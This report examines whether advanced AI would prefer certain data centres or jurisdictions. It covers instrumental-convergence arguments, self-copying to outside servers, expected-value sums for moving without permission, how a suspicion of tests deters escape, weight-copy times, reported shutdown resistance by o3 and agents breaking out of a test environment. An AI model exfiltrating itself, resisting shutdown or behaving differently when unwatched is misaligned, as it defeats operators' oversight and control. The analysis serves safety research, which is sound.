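# Would advanced AI systems prefer some countries or hardware to others?

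## What would it mean for an AI to prefer a place to run?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that runs on machines in a building, which a company operates and where at least one government's laws apply. At present, people decide where the system runs: a developer rents chips from a cloud provider or builds its own data centre. Hardly anyone has directly studied whether a far more capable system would come to favour some machines or countries over others. Relevant work is spread across the theory of goals, company law, the geography of computing, experiments on current systems, and a small philosophical literature on what an AI system is.

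Three claims are easily confused. An AI might be able to move to another machine or country if told to, which is a capability. It might be inclined to move without being told to, which is a propensity. Or its owners might move it for their own reasons. A map of the world's AI data centres is evidence about the owners' choices, not about the AI's inclinations.

### From a file to a running system

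Most of the systems in question are large language models, programs that respond to a prompt with text or, increasingly, with actions such as computer commands. Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy. To run the model, an operator must load the weights into the memory of accelerators, chips built for AI calculations. A large model usually needs several accelerators at once. Each running copy is called an instance, and the processing capacity available for training or running AI is called compute.

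A popular model runs as many instances at many sites. Software sends each user message to whichever machines are free, so a user's next message may go to different ones. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in their law article *How to Count AIs* (2026) that one conversation can involve several data centres on more than one continent.

An AI's location can mean four different things. It can mean the machine, which is a set of particular chips in a particular building with a particular power supply. It can mean the operator, the company that runs the building or rents out its chips. (The data centre and its operator together are the AI's host.) It can mean the jurisdiction, the country or state whose law applies to a machine, a company or an act. Finally, people often call a model "American" or "Chinese" when they mean only that its developer has its headquarters there, though the model may run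 somewhere else. An AI could in principle care about one of these and be indifferent to the rest.

### Several governments, one building

Suppose an American cloud company operates a data centre outside Nairobi, where a French developer rents accelerators to run a model that serves customers in Germany. Four governments can claim authority over activity on the same chips. Kenya has a claim under the territorial principle because the building is on its soil. The United States can claim authority over the operator under the nationality principle, which lets a state regulate its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. France can claim authority over the developer under the same principle. Germany has a claim because its residents' data is held in the building and because the territorial principle extends to conduct with substantial effects inside a country.

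Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) set out both principles in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* and warn that claiming jurisdiction is not the same as having control. Whether a government can access the data or restrict the computing depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation, and agreements between states. Kenya could send police to the site, while the US government would have to work through the company.

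They also tried to measure how often such claims overlap. Their dataset covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, collected through the third quarter of 2024. American companies operate 18 percent of the projects, but those projects account for 48 percent of total investment value, a rough proxy for compute. Among projects that reportedly involve AI, the American share of value is 56 percent. Confirmed domestic operators account for only 11 percent of total value, which is a problem for governments that paid for local data centres on grounds of sovereignty.

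From there the authors estimate how much of the world's compute American law might reach. They take a market-research figure of 54 percent for the share of capacity inside the United States and add the American-operated part of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The estimate that about three quarters is within American reach is rough. The true figure could well be lower, because investment value is a crude proxy and public information on Chinese data centres is thin. It could also be higher, because 36 percent of the value in the dataset has no known operator and the sum treats all of that as beyond American reach. Even so, an AI system that wanted to escape American law could not do so just by choosing a data centre abroad, and would also have to consider who runs it.

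### What counts as a preference

A host preference is a stable tendency of an AI to favour one host or jurisdiction over another when it can influence the choice. If its owners alone decide where it runs, its location is not evidence for or against a preference. The tendency must be stable because a system with varied outputs could favour almost any host once.

An AI could prefer a place to run as a final goal, which it wants for its own sake, or as an instrumental goal, which it wants because it helps with another goal. For example, a retired sailor may want to live by the sea because he loves it, while a fishmonger may want to live there to be near the supply of fish, and would move if the supply did. Most arguments for expecting AI to have such a preference concern instrumental goals. They rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share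 some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

A host preference could also be stated or revealed. A stated preference is what a system reports when asked, and a revealed preference is what its choices show. The two can differ, because a model trained on a lot of human opinion about countries can draw on it to answer "where would you like to run?", regardless of what it would do with real control over its own deployment. Since a host preference is a tendency to choose some hosts over others, revealed evidence should count for more.

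Philosophers disagree about whether a program can prefer anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The view does not require consciousness, and even very simple creatures can qualify. Goldstein and Levinstein also consider a model's internals, asking whether it has representations of the world along with dispositions to act. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by speaking of "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, considers this too generous because, by the same standard, ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, quasi-desired to know more about the person typing. To Congdon, the difference between ELIZA and a modern model does not feel like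 one of degree.

For the practical question, behaviour is enough to establish a preference. Arbel and colleagues take this view of AI agents generally, using the example of the dodder, a parasitic vine that grows towards tomato plants rather than wheat when it can reach either. Anyone can predict which plant it will climb without deciding whether vines have desires. But such a loose standard could count nearly everything as having preferences, so the definition needs testing on cases where that would be a mistake.

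### Three test cases

The first case is a scheduler, an ordinary program that sends each computing job to whichever of a cloud provider's regions is cheapest that hour. An interpretationist might say that it wants cheap computing, and that description does predict what it will do. But the want, if it has one, is about price. If the cheapest region swapped prices with another, the scheduler would switch to the other. A person also wrote the rule, and the jobs the scheduler places are other programs. It is automatically carrying out its owner's choice, which is not a host preference.

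An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, could do the scheduler's job. Suppose its user tells it to cut the cloud bill, and it moves the company's workload from Frankfurt to Oregon, which nobody had mentioned. Arbel and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent finds its hardware too slow and moves the processing to the cloud. They would call this a real decision, since no human made it. That seems right, but choosing Oregon does not yet amount to preferring it, because the agent chose it to meet the user's goal and Oregon was cheaper.

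To test whether an agent has a host preference beyond what its instruction explains, a researcher could set the prices equal, hold speed and reliability constant, and run the task many times. If the choices scatter, the instruction alone explains the agent's behavior. If the agent keeps choosing Oregon, especially when Frankfurt is slightly cheaper, it has a host preference, and the amount of the user's money it gives up measures how strong that preference is. The preference might still be trivial. A model could have picked up the habit from example code that happened to name one region as the default, which would fit the definition but reveal very little about what the system was trying to achieve.

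The third agent has a bookkeeping task and, unasked, copies itself to a server that belongs to another company. This is the case people have in mind when they worry about the subject, and it can count as host preference in the full sense. Researchers need to check whether it happens again when they repeat the run and reword the instructions, and whether the destination matters. An agent that faces shutdown and copies itself to the first open server it finds has shown a preference for running over not running, but not for one server over another. If the agent passes over nearer servers to reach an operator that keeps no records, or repeatedly copies itself to the same country, then it is choosing among hosts.

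Many AI systems could show a striking pattern in where they run without any of them preferring those places. Suppose stray copies of a model land on servers at random, and strict operators delete them while careless ones do not. After a year, most surviving copies would be on careless operators' servers. This is a selection effect, which arises because some systems spread and others do not, regardless of what any of them wants.

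### What would hold the preference

In the bookkeeping case, it is unclear what copied itself. The weights are an obvious candidate, but a poor one if the holder of a preference has to be able to act. According to Congdon, Chalmers argues that a user isn't talking to the weights, because numbers alone compute nothing, or to the hardware instance, because many chats share the same chips and any one chat may move between them. Chalmers proposes that the user is talking to a virtual entity tied to a conversation and its memory. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, offers an Amazon shopping cart as a comparison, since it is one cart to the shopper although machines around the world keep it running.

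If Chalmers is right, a preference for one particular machine seems odd, because whatever would hold that preference changes machines all the time and continues to exist. A preference about operators or laws makes more sense, because a single conversation may run on a hundred chips while staying with one company.

The remaining candidate is a character, a lasting way of responding that shows up across instances. *The Pando Problem*, another forum post, points out that the weights behind Claude, the polite assistant made by Anthropic, could equally support a sneaky character the post calls Fraud. Claude and Fraud might prefer quite different places to run. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, argues that another model, or even a human mimic, could reproduce the same recognisable character, and that a single conversation could lose the character it began with. Loi's argument is conditional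 and comes with no experiment, but if it is right, a preference that belongs to a character could outlive the model in which researchers found it.

Arbel and colleagues want to count AI agents by their goals, and how we count them has practical consequences. If all instances of a model share one set of goals, ending a single conversation doesn't set those goals back, so there is little reason to resist. But if each conversation has its own goals, ending it is a kind of death. Similarly, copying the weights to an outside server is an escape only if the copy is the same agent as the one that wanted to leave. Some goals are also indexical, meaning that they refer to the agent who holds them. A climber who wants to stand on Kilimanjaro, for example, is not satisfied when a friend gets there. If an AI's goal is that the work gets done, it has reason to care where some copy runs, but if its goal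 is to do the work itself, it has reason to care where this particular copy runs.

There is little evidence about which of these describes real systems. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 resisted shutdown less when its instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". They take this and a related result to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the wording made a difference only for o3 among the models tested, and the two phrasings are different instructions, so it would be rash to infer a theory of the self from this result.

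The oldest treatment of the problem, Dennett's story *Where Am I?* (1978), is still one of the most useful. Surgeons move the narrator's brain to a vat in Houston and connect it by radio to his body, which sets off for Tulsa to recover a buried warhead. He wonders whether he is where his body is, where his brain is, or wherever his point of view seems to be. He later decides he is in two places at once, and finds that the answer no longer seems to matter much. He also asks which state should try him if his body robs a bank in California while his brain is in Texas. If the authorities sent only his brain to Leavenworth prison, he reflects, he would hardly mind and would think of himself as a free man.

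His calm ends when he learns that the laboratory has built a computer duplicate of his brain that can control his body just as well. He has the connections locked and the power supply guarded, and he carries the only master switch on his belt. He doesn't mind where the machine that does his thinking is, but he cares a great deal about who controls it. The story is a thought experiment about a man and proves nothing about software, but an AI might also care about control and not location, and anyone who looked only for a favourite country would miss that. The ending also illustrates how copies that start with the same preferences could come to differ. The brain and the duplicate drift out of step, and one of them spends two miserable weeks stuck in a body that the other controls.

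Researchers can look for a host preference without resolving any of this, by testing whether it depends on the model's weights, its character or the particular instance. If fresh instances of a model tend to favour the same host whatever character they are given, the preference belongs to the weights. If it appears with some characters and not others while the weights stay the same, it belongs to the character. If one long-running agent with its own memory has it and new copies do not, it belongs to that instance. These comparisons need many trials and some caution because, as Arbel and colleagues observe, two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

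## Why might almost any goal give an AI a reason to care where it runs?

The main reason to expect an AI to care where it runs comes from goals that have nothing to do with places. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example, in the accompanying *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that only wants to play chess. It will try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. He also expected it to break into other machines, copy itself onto them and take resources, because more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal.

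Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its general form and named it instrumental convergence. He expected many intelligent agents to share the instrumental goals of surviving, keeping their present goals, reasoning better, improving their technology and gaining more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most adults feel no urge to file a tax return but do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want. An AI might seek a better place to run for the same kind of reason.

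Neither of them was writing about the choice between data centres. Bostrom comes closest when he notes that extra computing would let a superintelligence run faster and for longer, and that other extra resources could go into backups and defences. Applied to hosts, the argument needs five premises:

1. The AI has at least one goal that outlasts a single task.
2. More compute and longer operation would serve that goal.
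3. Hosts differ in how much compute they give the AI and how long they let it run.
4. The AI can tell which hosts are better.
5. The AI can affect where it runs.

If all five hold, the AI has an instrumental reason to favour some hosts over others.

### Staying or moving

Suppose an AI wants to prove as many theorems as it can. The numbers here are invented. On its present host, it has a 90 percent chance of running long enough to achieve 100 units of success, and otherwise it achieves nothing. On another host, it would have a 95 percent chance of running long enough to achieve 200 units. But it would have to move there without permission. The attempt has a 60 percent chance of working, and the AI would be shut down if it failed.

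Stay: 0.90 × 100 = 90

Move: 0.60 × 0.95 × 200 = 114

An agent that maximises its expected achievement would move, even though moving gives it a 43 percent chance of achieving nothing, compared with 10 percent if it stays. Moving breaks even with staying when the chance of success, p, satisfies p × 0.95 × 200 = 90, which makes p about 47 percent.

That threshold depends heavily on how much better the new host is. If moving would increase output tenfold, the AI should try even with a 10 percent chance of success. If moving would increase output by 10 percent, the attempt would need an 86 percent chance of success, and with no increase it would need about 95 percent. So ordinary differences between data centres would justify a move only if it were very likely to succeed.

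The value of an attempt also depends on what happens if it fails. If the operators simply returned the AI to its old host, it would lose nothing by trying, and the attempt would be worth 0.60 × 190 + 0.40 × 90 = 150.

Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that all such arguments rely on the claim that certain means "promote" an agent's goals, so they need an account of what promoting a goal is. In the calculation, moving raises the AI's expected total from 90 to 114 but cuts its chance of reaching at least 100 units from 90 percent to 57 percent. Whether moving promotes the goal depends on whether the goal concerns the expected total or the chance of reaching 100 units.

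### Do compute and time serve almost any goal?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical defence of the second premise. It studies Markov decision processes, simplified worlds in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. In the paper's small example, the agent starts at a junction. It can go right into a room with two states and settle in either, go left into a similar room where it can settle in only one, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave.

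They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many rewards it might turn out to have:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from state s onwards if it acted optimally. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent has no control over it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the next step's reward counts relative to this one's. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

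If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With nine such states to choose from, the power is 9/10, and with ten it is 10/11. Going from one state to two therefore adds much more power than going from nine to ten, so an AI in this position would gain a lot from staying in operation but little from having one more acceptable host.

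The theorem concerns the different ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. The agent's options on the right include a copy of its options under shutdown, with the states renamed. Turner and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, at least as many shuffles favour the branch with more options as favour the other. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthen the result for the same small world: an agent that maximises its average reward does best by avoiding shutdown under at least three quarters of the shuffles. In larger worlds the share may be far higher, and they suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

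The proof assumes a finite number of states and an agent that always acts optimally. The warning about shutdown also depends on modelling shutdown as a state the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real systems might seek power on a large scale, and they leave extending the proof to trained systems for later work.

The theorem applies to a choice between two hosts only if one offers everything the other does and something more. Real hosts seldom meet this condition, because one may have more chips while another has an operator that leaves its customers' models alone. Tarsney (2025) describes this difficulty more generally in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but argues that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without substantive information about its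 final goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a sharper objection to counting options. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most ways of shuffling the rewards favour entering it. Defenders of the argument could accept this, but then they would also have to accept that a developer could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Or they could reply that a clever agent would see that Dreamland amounts to shutdown, but then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do. Counting hosts would have the same problem, since a data centre can be modelled as one state or ten thousand.

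He also doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by shuffling rewards. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, he would be a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow concedes more to the convergence argument than most critics do. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably choose. In a one-off decision between any two options, such as staying and moving, her desires are equally likely to favour either. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might get more computers, or it might prefer not to take time away from calculating.

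Gallow does find three biases. Sia leans towards choices that leave less to chance, in many decisions towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later. A simple game shows why she favours having more choices. Each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Only one plan takes the first prize and all the others begin by waiting, so she will almost certainly wait.

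An AI like Sia might therefore prefer a host it could easily leave. But preferring to have further choices is different from preferring to survive. Gallow imagines Sia choosing between certain safety, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play if she decides by comparing whole plans, because more plans continue past the first shot. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains grains of truth but is mostly false. He thinks it gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

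These criticisms weaken the claim about "almost any goal" more than they weaken the premise for AI that people would actually build. Nobody plans to sell an AI with random goals. Customers want AI to write software and discover drugs, and more compute usually helps with both. That observation supports the premise for such systems, with little need for the theorem. But the argument then depends on which goals training produces, and some of those may give an AI reasons not to move.

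### Goals that end

Bostrom limits the survival argument to goals that extend some way into the future. An AI whose only goal is to answer the question in front of it has no reason to keep itself running after it answers. In Gallow's example, an AI named Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Acquiring resources would be irrational for Sia because it would delay the milk.

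Moving takes time too. Suppose copying the weights to a new site and starting them up takes six hours, and the AI would then work twice as fast. The AI should stay where it is for any job that would take less than twelve hours there, even if the move carries no risk.

A goal can also have a ceiling. If 100 units fully meet the goal in the earlier example, the extra output is worthless, and moving is worth

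0.60 × 0.95 × 100 = 57

against 90 for staying. The AI stays. It would still gain a little from a host that was more likely to last, but the attempt would need about a 95 percent chance of success to be worth making.

Bostrom replies with the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then keep checking. Each check helps less than the last, but if the agent gives up nothing to get the resources and has nothing better to do, it would keep acquiring them. This reasoning doesn't justify the risky move, because there the agent would be staking a 90 percent chance of success on a slightly better one. An AI with a modest goal might accept a better host if someone offered it, but never take a risk to get one.

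The goal has to persist as well as concern the future. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI could rationally let its operator train it to want something else, and it would have less reason to avoid operators that retrain their models.

Gallow's second bias goes in the opposite direction. Suppose Sia will choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, and can first change her desires so that she is sure to pick *a*. If she cares only about the prize, keeping her desires gets her the one she now prefers. Changing them gets her *a* even if she now prefers *b*, so it can leave her worse off but never better off. Gallow finds that she is still more likely to keep her desires in this case even if she also cares about what her desires are, but he does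 not claim that this holds in every decision.

On Bostrom's account, preserving an AI's goal matters more than preserving the particular copy that holds it. He notes that software can switch bodies or duplicate itself, so an AI might put little value on the survival of any one physical machine.

### Telling hosts apart, and reaching them

Hosts clearly differ in chips, law and staff, but an AI can act on these differences only if it knows about them. A running instance may learn about its surroundings only from its instructions and software tools. It may know its current host well from experience but the alternative only from a sales page. In that case, the bias Gallow describes towards leaving less to chance would, if anything, favour staying.

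An AI also has to consider that an apparent chance to leave might be a test. Bostrom raises an extreme version of this, in which a superintelligence suspects that its whole world is a simulation run by another superintelligence. A more ordinary suspicion is enough to change the AI's choice here. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its operators planted the opportunity and will shut it down if it tries. That lowers its chance of success from 60 to 42 percent and the value of moving to about 80, so it stays. It would stay if it put the chance of a test anywhere above about 21 percent. Operators could therefore deter some attempts by being known to run tests, but a researcher who saw an AI stay would then learn less about what it wanted.

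An AI without network access or money can't move to a better host, even if it prefers one. Even a capable AI might find that others have already taken the better hosts. Bostrom allows that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that compete with others of similar power or lack easy ways to acquire resources. This describes the market for accelerators reasonably well, since governments and companies already compete for them.

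### A reason to care and a reason to act

Even if all the premises hold, it doesn't follow that the AI will try to move. Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. He says informal versions of the convergence argument conflate the claim that something would be useful to have with the claim that pursuing it would be rational once an agent has weighed the drawbacks, the risks and its other options.

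Some people reply that a superintelligence would face lower costs. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of the AI's desires that nobody has. He is right about costs, but he leaves out the chance of success. A more capable AI may well be better at getting out and less likely to be caught, whatever it wants. If the chance of success in the example rises from 60 percent to nearly 100, moving is better even when the new host offers no extra output. Tarsney reaches a related conclusion, that instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

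Thorstad distinguishes three claims, while Gallow distinguishes two. The first is that certain things would help achieve a wide range of goals, the second is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things, and the third is that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

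Thorstad's main target is the third claim, which is much stronger than a host preference requires. An AI that steers its jobs towards a reliable operator when it can has a host preference, without having done anything like robbing a bank. Someone could agree with everything he says about catastrophe and still expect mild preferences of this kind to be common. His argument does show that a mild preference is poor evidence of a strong one, because an AI that picks the better host when both are on offer may give up very little, or risk nothing, to get it.

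### Training an AI to defer

Developers could also train an AI to leave the choice of host to its operators. All five premises could then be true, and the AI might still never try to move.

In the worked example, deference can be a penalty that the AI assigns to acting against its operators' wishes. Moving is worth 24 units more than staying, so any penalty above 24 keeps the AI in place. But a better offer can outweigh a fixed penalty. A host with ten times the output would make moving worth 570 units, which is 480 more than staying, so the penalty would have to exceed 480. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for a severe form of this problem, in which an agent could value achievable success at some goal enough to outweigh the harm of human disempowerment. He doubts that developers will build such agents.

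If an AI is flatly forbidden to move, no benefit of moving can outweigh the ban, but somebody has to define what counts as moving. It is unclear, for example, whether an AI has moved if it pays a contractor to run part of its work on another company's machines. Omohundro expected intelligent systems to treat barriers to self-improvement as problems to solve. He thought that even a system with a built-in revulsion to changing its own code might build a proxy agent to do the work for it.

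This prediction is hard to reconcile with another of Omohundro's claims, that AI systems will generally protect their utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes that guide their choices. If deference is one of an AI's goals, the AI has as much reason to protect it as the chess robot has to protect its goal of playing chess. An AI would have reason to look for loopholes only if the rule were added to goals that conflict with it.

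So a lot depends on whether training can make deference part of an AI's goals. Thorstad is fairly optimistic. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that a modern model understands instructions better than the literal-minded machines in older thought experiments. But the answer is a stated preference, and the question was not about the model's own survival or resources.

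Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain how training an AI not to seek power could fail. Trainers can penalise power-seeking when they notice it, but it often leads to useful results, which they reward. If they miss some attempts and reward the results, a system could learn to seek power discreetly, or only when nobody is watching closely. An AI trained this way might leave its host alone throughout testing and behave differently when it judged that no one would see.

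A learned habit can also turn into a goal. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. It collected keys and ignored the chests in places where keys were plentiful. An AI that had always done better with more compute might likewise come to want compute for its own sake, and a limit on its original task would then no longer limit how much compute it wanted. Thorstad replies that such failures become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on more varied material, and that many of the known examples involve very simple systems. His paper appeared before reports in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had broken out of their test environment, so its survey of failures is out of date.

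Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his collaborators have suggested making the AI uncertain about its goal. The AI tries to do what a human wants without being sure what that is, so it treats the human's decision to switch it off as evidence about what the human wants. It would likewise treat a refusal to let it change hosts as evidence that the move is a bad idea. This works as long as the AI believes that the human knows better.

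Even an AI with no deference in its goals might do better to ask. Suppose its operators have a 30 percent chance of agreeing to a move and a refusal leaves it where it was. Asking is then worth

0.30 × 190 + 0.70 × 90 = 120

which beats the 114 it could expect from moving without permission. Any chance of approval above 24 percent gives the same result, provided that the AI accepts a refusal. If operators never agree to such requests, asking is worth no more than staying put, and this reason not to go behind their backs disappears.

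## Which differences in hardware and location would matter?

The instrumental argument assumes that hosts differ in ways that affect an AI's work. How much those differences matter depends on the AI's size. A small model can run on so many machines that it has little reason to prefer one over another, while the largest models need expensive equipment that most countries don't have.

### How much hardware a model needs

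Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, and stores each one in a single byte. The weights then take up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB), of accelerator memory. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre accelerator, has 141 GB of memory, so eight of them are just enough:

8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

Manufacturers sell eight of these chips as a single server. The spare 128 GB holds intermediate results for the conversations the model is handling, so an operator running many conversations at once would want more than one server.

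A model with fewer parameters needs much less, and so does one that stores each parameter less precisely, usually at some cost in accuracy.

| Model | Memory for weights | Enough hardware to run it | Time to copy at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1,000 GB | eight H200s | 2.2 hours |
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 500 GB | four H200s | 1.1 hours |
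| 27 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 54 GB | one 80 GB accelerator | 7 minutes |
| 27 billion parameters, half a byte each | 13.5 GB | a high-end gaming card | 2 minutes |

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it at a billion bits per second takes 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours. Even a very large model could therefore be copied out of a data centre in an afternoon over a good office connection if nobody stopped the transfer, though finding somewhere to run it would be harder.

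A large model can run with less memory by keeping most of its weights on a disk and reading them in as needed. But if the disk delivers 5 GB a second and the model uses all its weights for every word, each word takes more than three minutes. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time, so they would run faster than this, but still far slower than on a proper server.

A 27-billion-parameter system could therefore run in almost any data centre with modern accelerators and on many desktop computers, while a trillion-parameter system would have fewer options. As long as the most capable models are also the largest, the systems best able to plan a move will have the fewest places to go. The link between size and capability already has exceptions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that performs comparably to xAI's Grok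 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

The amount of hardware matters too. It is easy to find enough for one copy of a small model, but an AI that wanted to run a hundred thousand copies of itself, or to train a successor, would need a large data centre even if it were a small model.

### Where the machines are

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) made the first attempt to map where cloud customers can rent such chips. In October 2023 they checked the websites and customer interfaces of six large providers, three American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). They listed every cloud region (a cluster of linked data centres near a named city) and recorded which of five Nvidia accelerators a customer could rent there.

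They found 187 regions in 39 countries, but only 101 regions, in 30 countries, offered any of the five chips. China had 27 of those regions and the United States had 22. Only eight American regions and one Dutch region offered the H100, the most powerful of the five at the time. Most of the Chinese regions relied on the V100, a chip from 2017. A V100 has at most 32 GB of memory, so the trillion-parameter model would need 32 of them.

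The researchers used these counts to sort the world into three groups. The "Compute North" consists of the United States, China and 15 other countries with chips suited to training. The "Compute South" is 13 countries whose older chips are better suited to running finished models. Everywhere else is the "Compute Desert", where these providers have no accelerators.

The census counts cloud regions, not chips, and it leaves out private clusters and the accelerators that Google designs for itself. The ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed generally thought that American regions had more chips of any given type, but none would or could give numbers. The census also goes out of date quickly. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions in 2023, none with accelerators. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, now lists a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that would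 draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce.

More recent estimates measure computing performance directly. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's accelerator clusters and China had 15 percent. Epoch's newer *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is nearly as large as the share of the world's compute that Richardson and colleagues, starting from a lower figure, thought American law could reach at home and abroad.

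China's share of compute is the least certain. A Federal Reserve note (2026) treats the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because little information is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute.

Despite these shares, a single copy of even a very large model could run in many countries. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. If 18 percent of that is outside the United States and China, other countries have the equivalent of about 3 million H100s, enough for hundreds of thousands of eight-chip servers. This estimate is rough because it combines two sources that measure slightly different things. Other customers also already use most of those machines.

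It has fewer operators to choose from. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American, together hold 71 percent of the world's AI compute.

### Why training and running favour different sites

A training run needs thousands of accelerators that repeatedly exchange results and wait for one another, so one slow chip or link delays the rest. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, writes that training clusters can need hundreds of megawatts and that their demand swings quickly enough to strain the local grid. Few sites can supply that much power. The record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

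Almost all that power turns into heat. Cruzes puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack (the cabinet that holds the servers). Many racks of accelerators now exceed that limit, so the operator has to pipe liquid to the chips. An older building may have neither the plumbing nor the water permit for this.

Running a finished model is less demanding. Each copy needs only one or a few servers, and the copies don't have to stay synchronised, so an operator can spread them around the world. Their distance from users matters more. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal from Frankfurt to Oregon and back, about 16,600 kilometres in a straight line, takes at least 83 milliseconds. Someone already waiting several seconds for a written answer won't notice the delay, but someone talking to a voice assistant might. An agent running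 in Oregon that has to consult a database in Frankfurt a thousand times in a row would lose at least 83 seconds.

Cruzes rates training as the least portable kind of AI work, while the experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed said that developers could usually send their training to the United States without much loss of performance. Both can be true. Nobody is waiting for an answer from a training run, so a developer can start it at any site in the world that is big enough, but moving it later means finding another site of the same size. Cruzes rates analysing data in batches as the most portable work, because it can wait for cheap power.

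If an AI were choosing for itself, how much delay mattered would depend on its goal. An AI that trades shares or runs a factory would need to be close to the exchange or the machines, but one that proves theorems could run in the middle of a desert because it has no users to be near.

The age of the chips matters in both cases. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a finding that the energy efficiency of accelerators has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, five-year-old chips do roughly a quarter of the work of new ones for the same electricity. An AI that only wanted to keep running could put up with that, but it would be a bigger problem for one that wanted to train a competitive successor. Training would also take longer at a smaller data centre. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity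 of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest. A run that takes a month at Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger if both sites used their capacity equally well.

Companies weigh many of the same things when they choose sites, along with how quickly they can get permits and a grid connection. Those constraints are tightening in the United States (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), while Gulf states offer energy and capital.

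### The case for cold places

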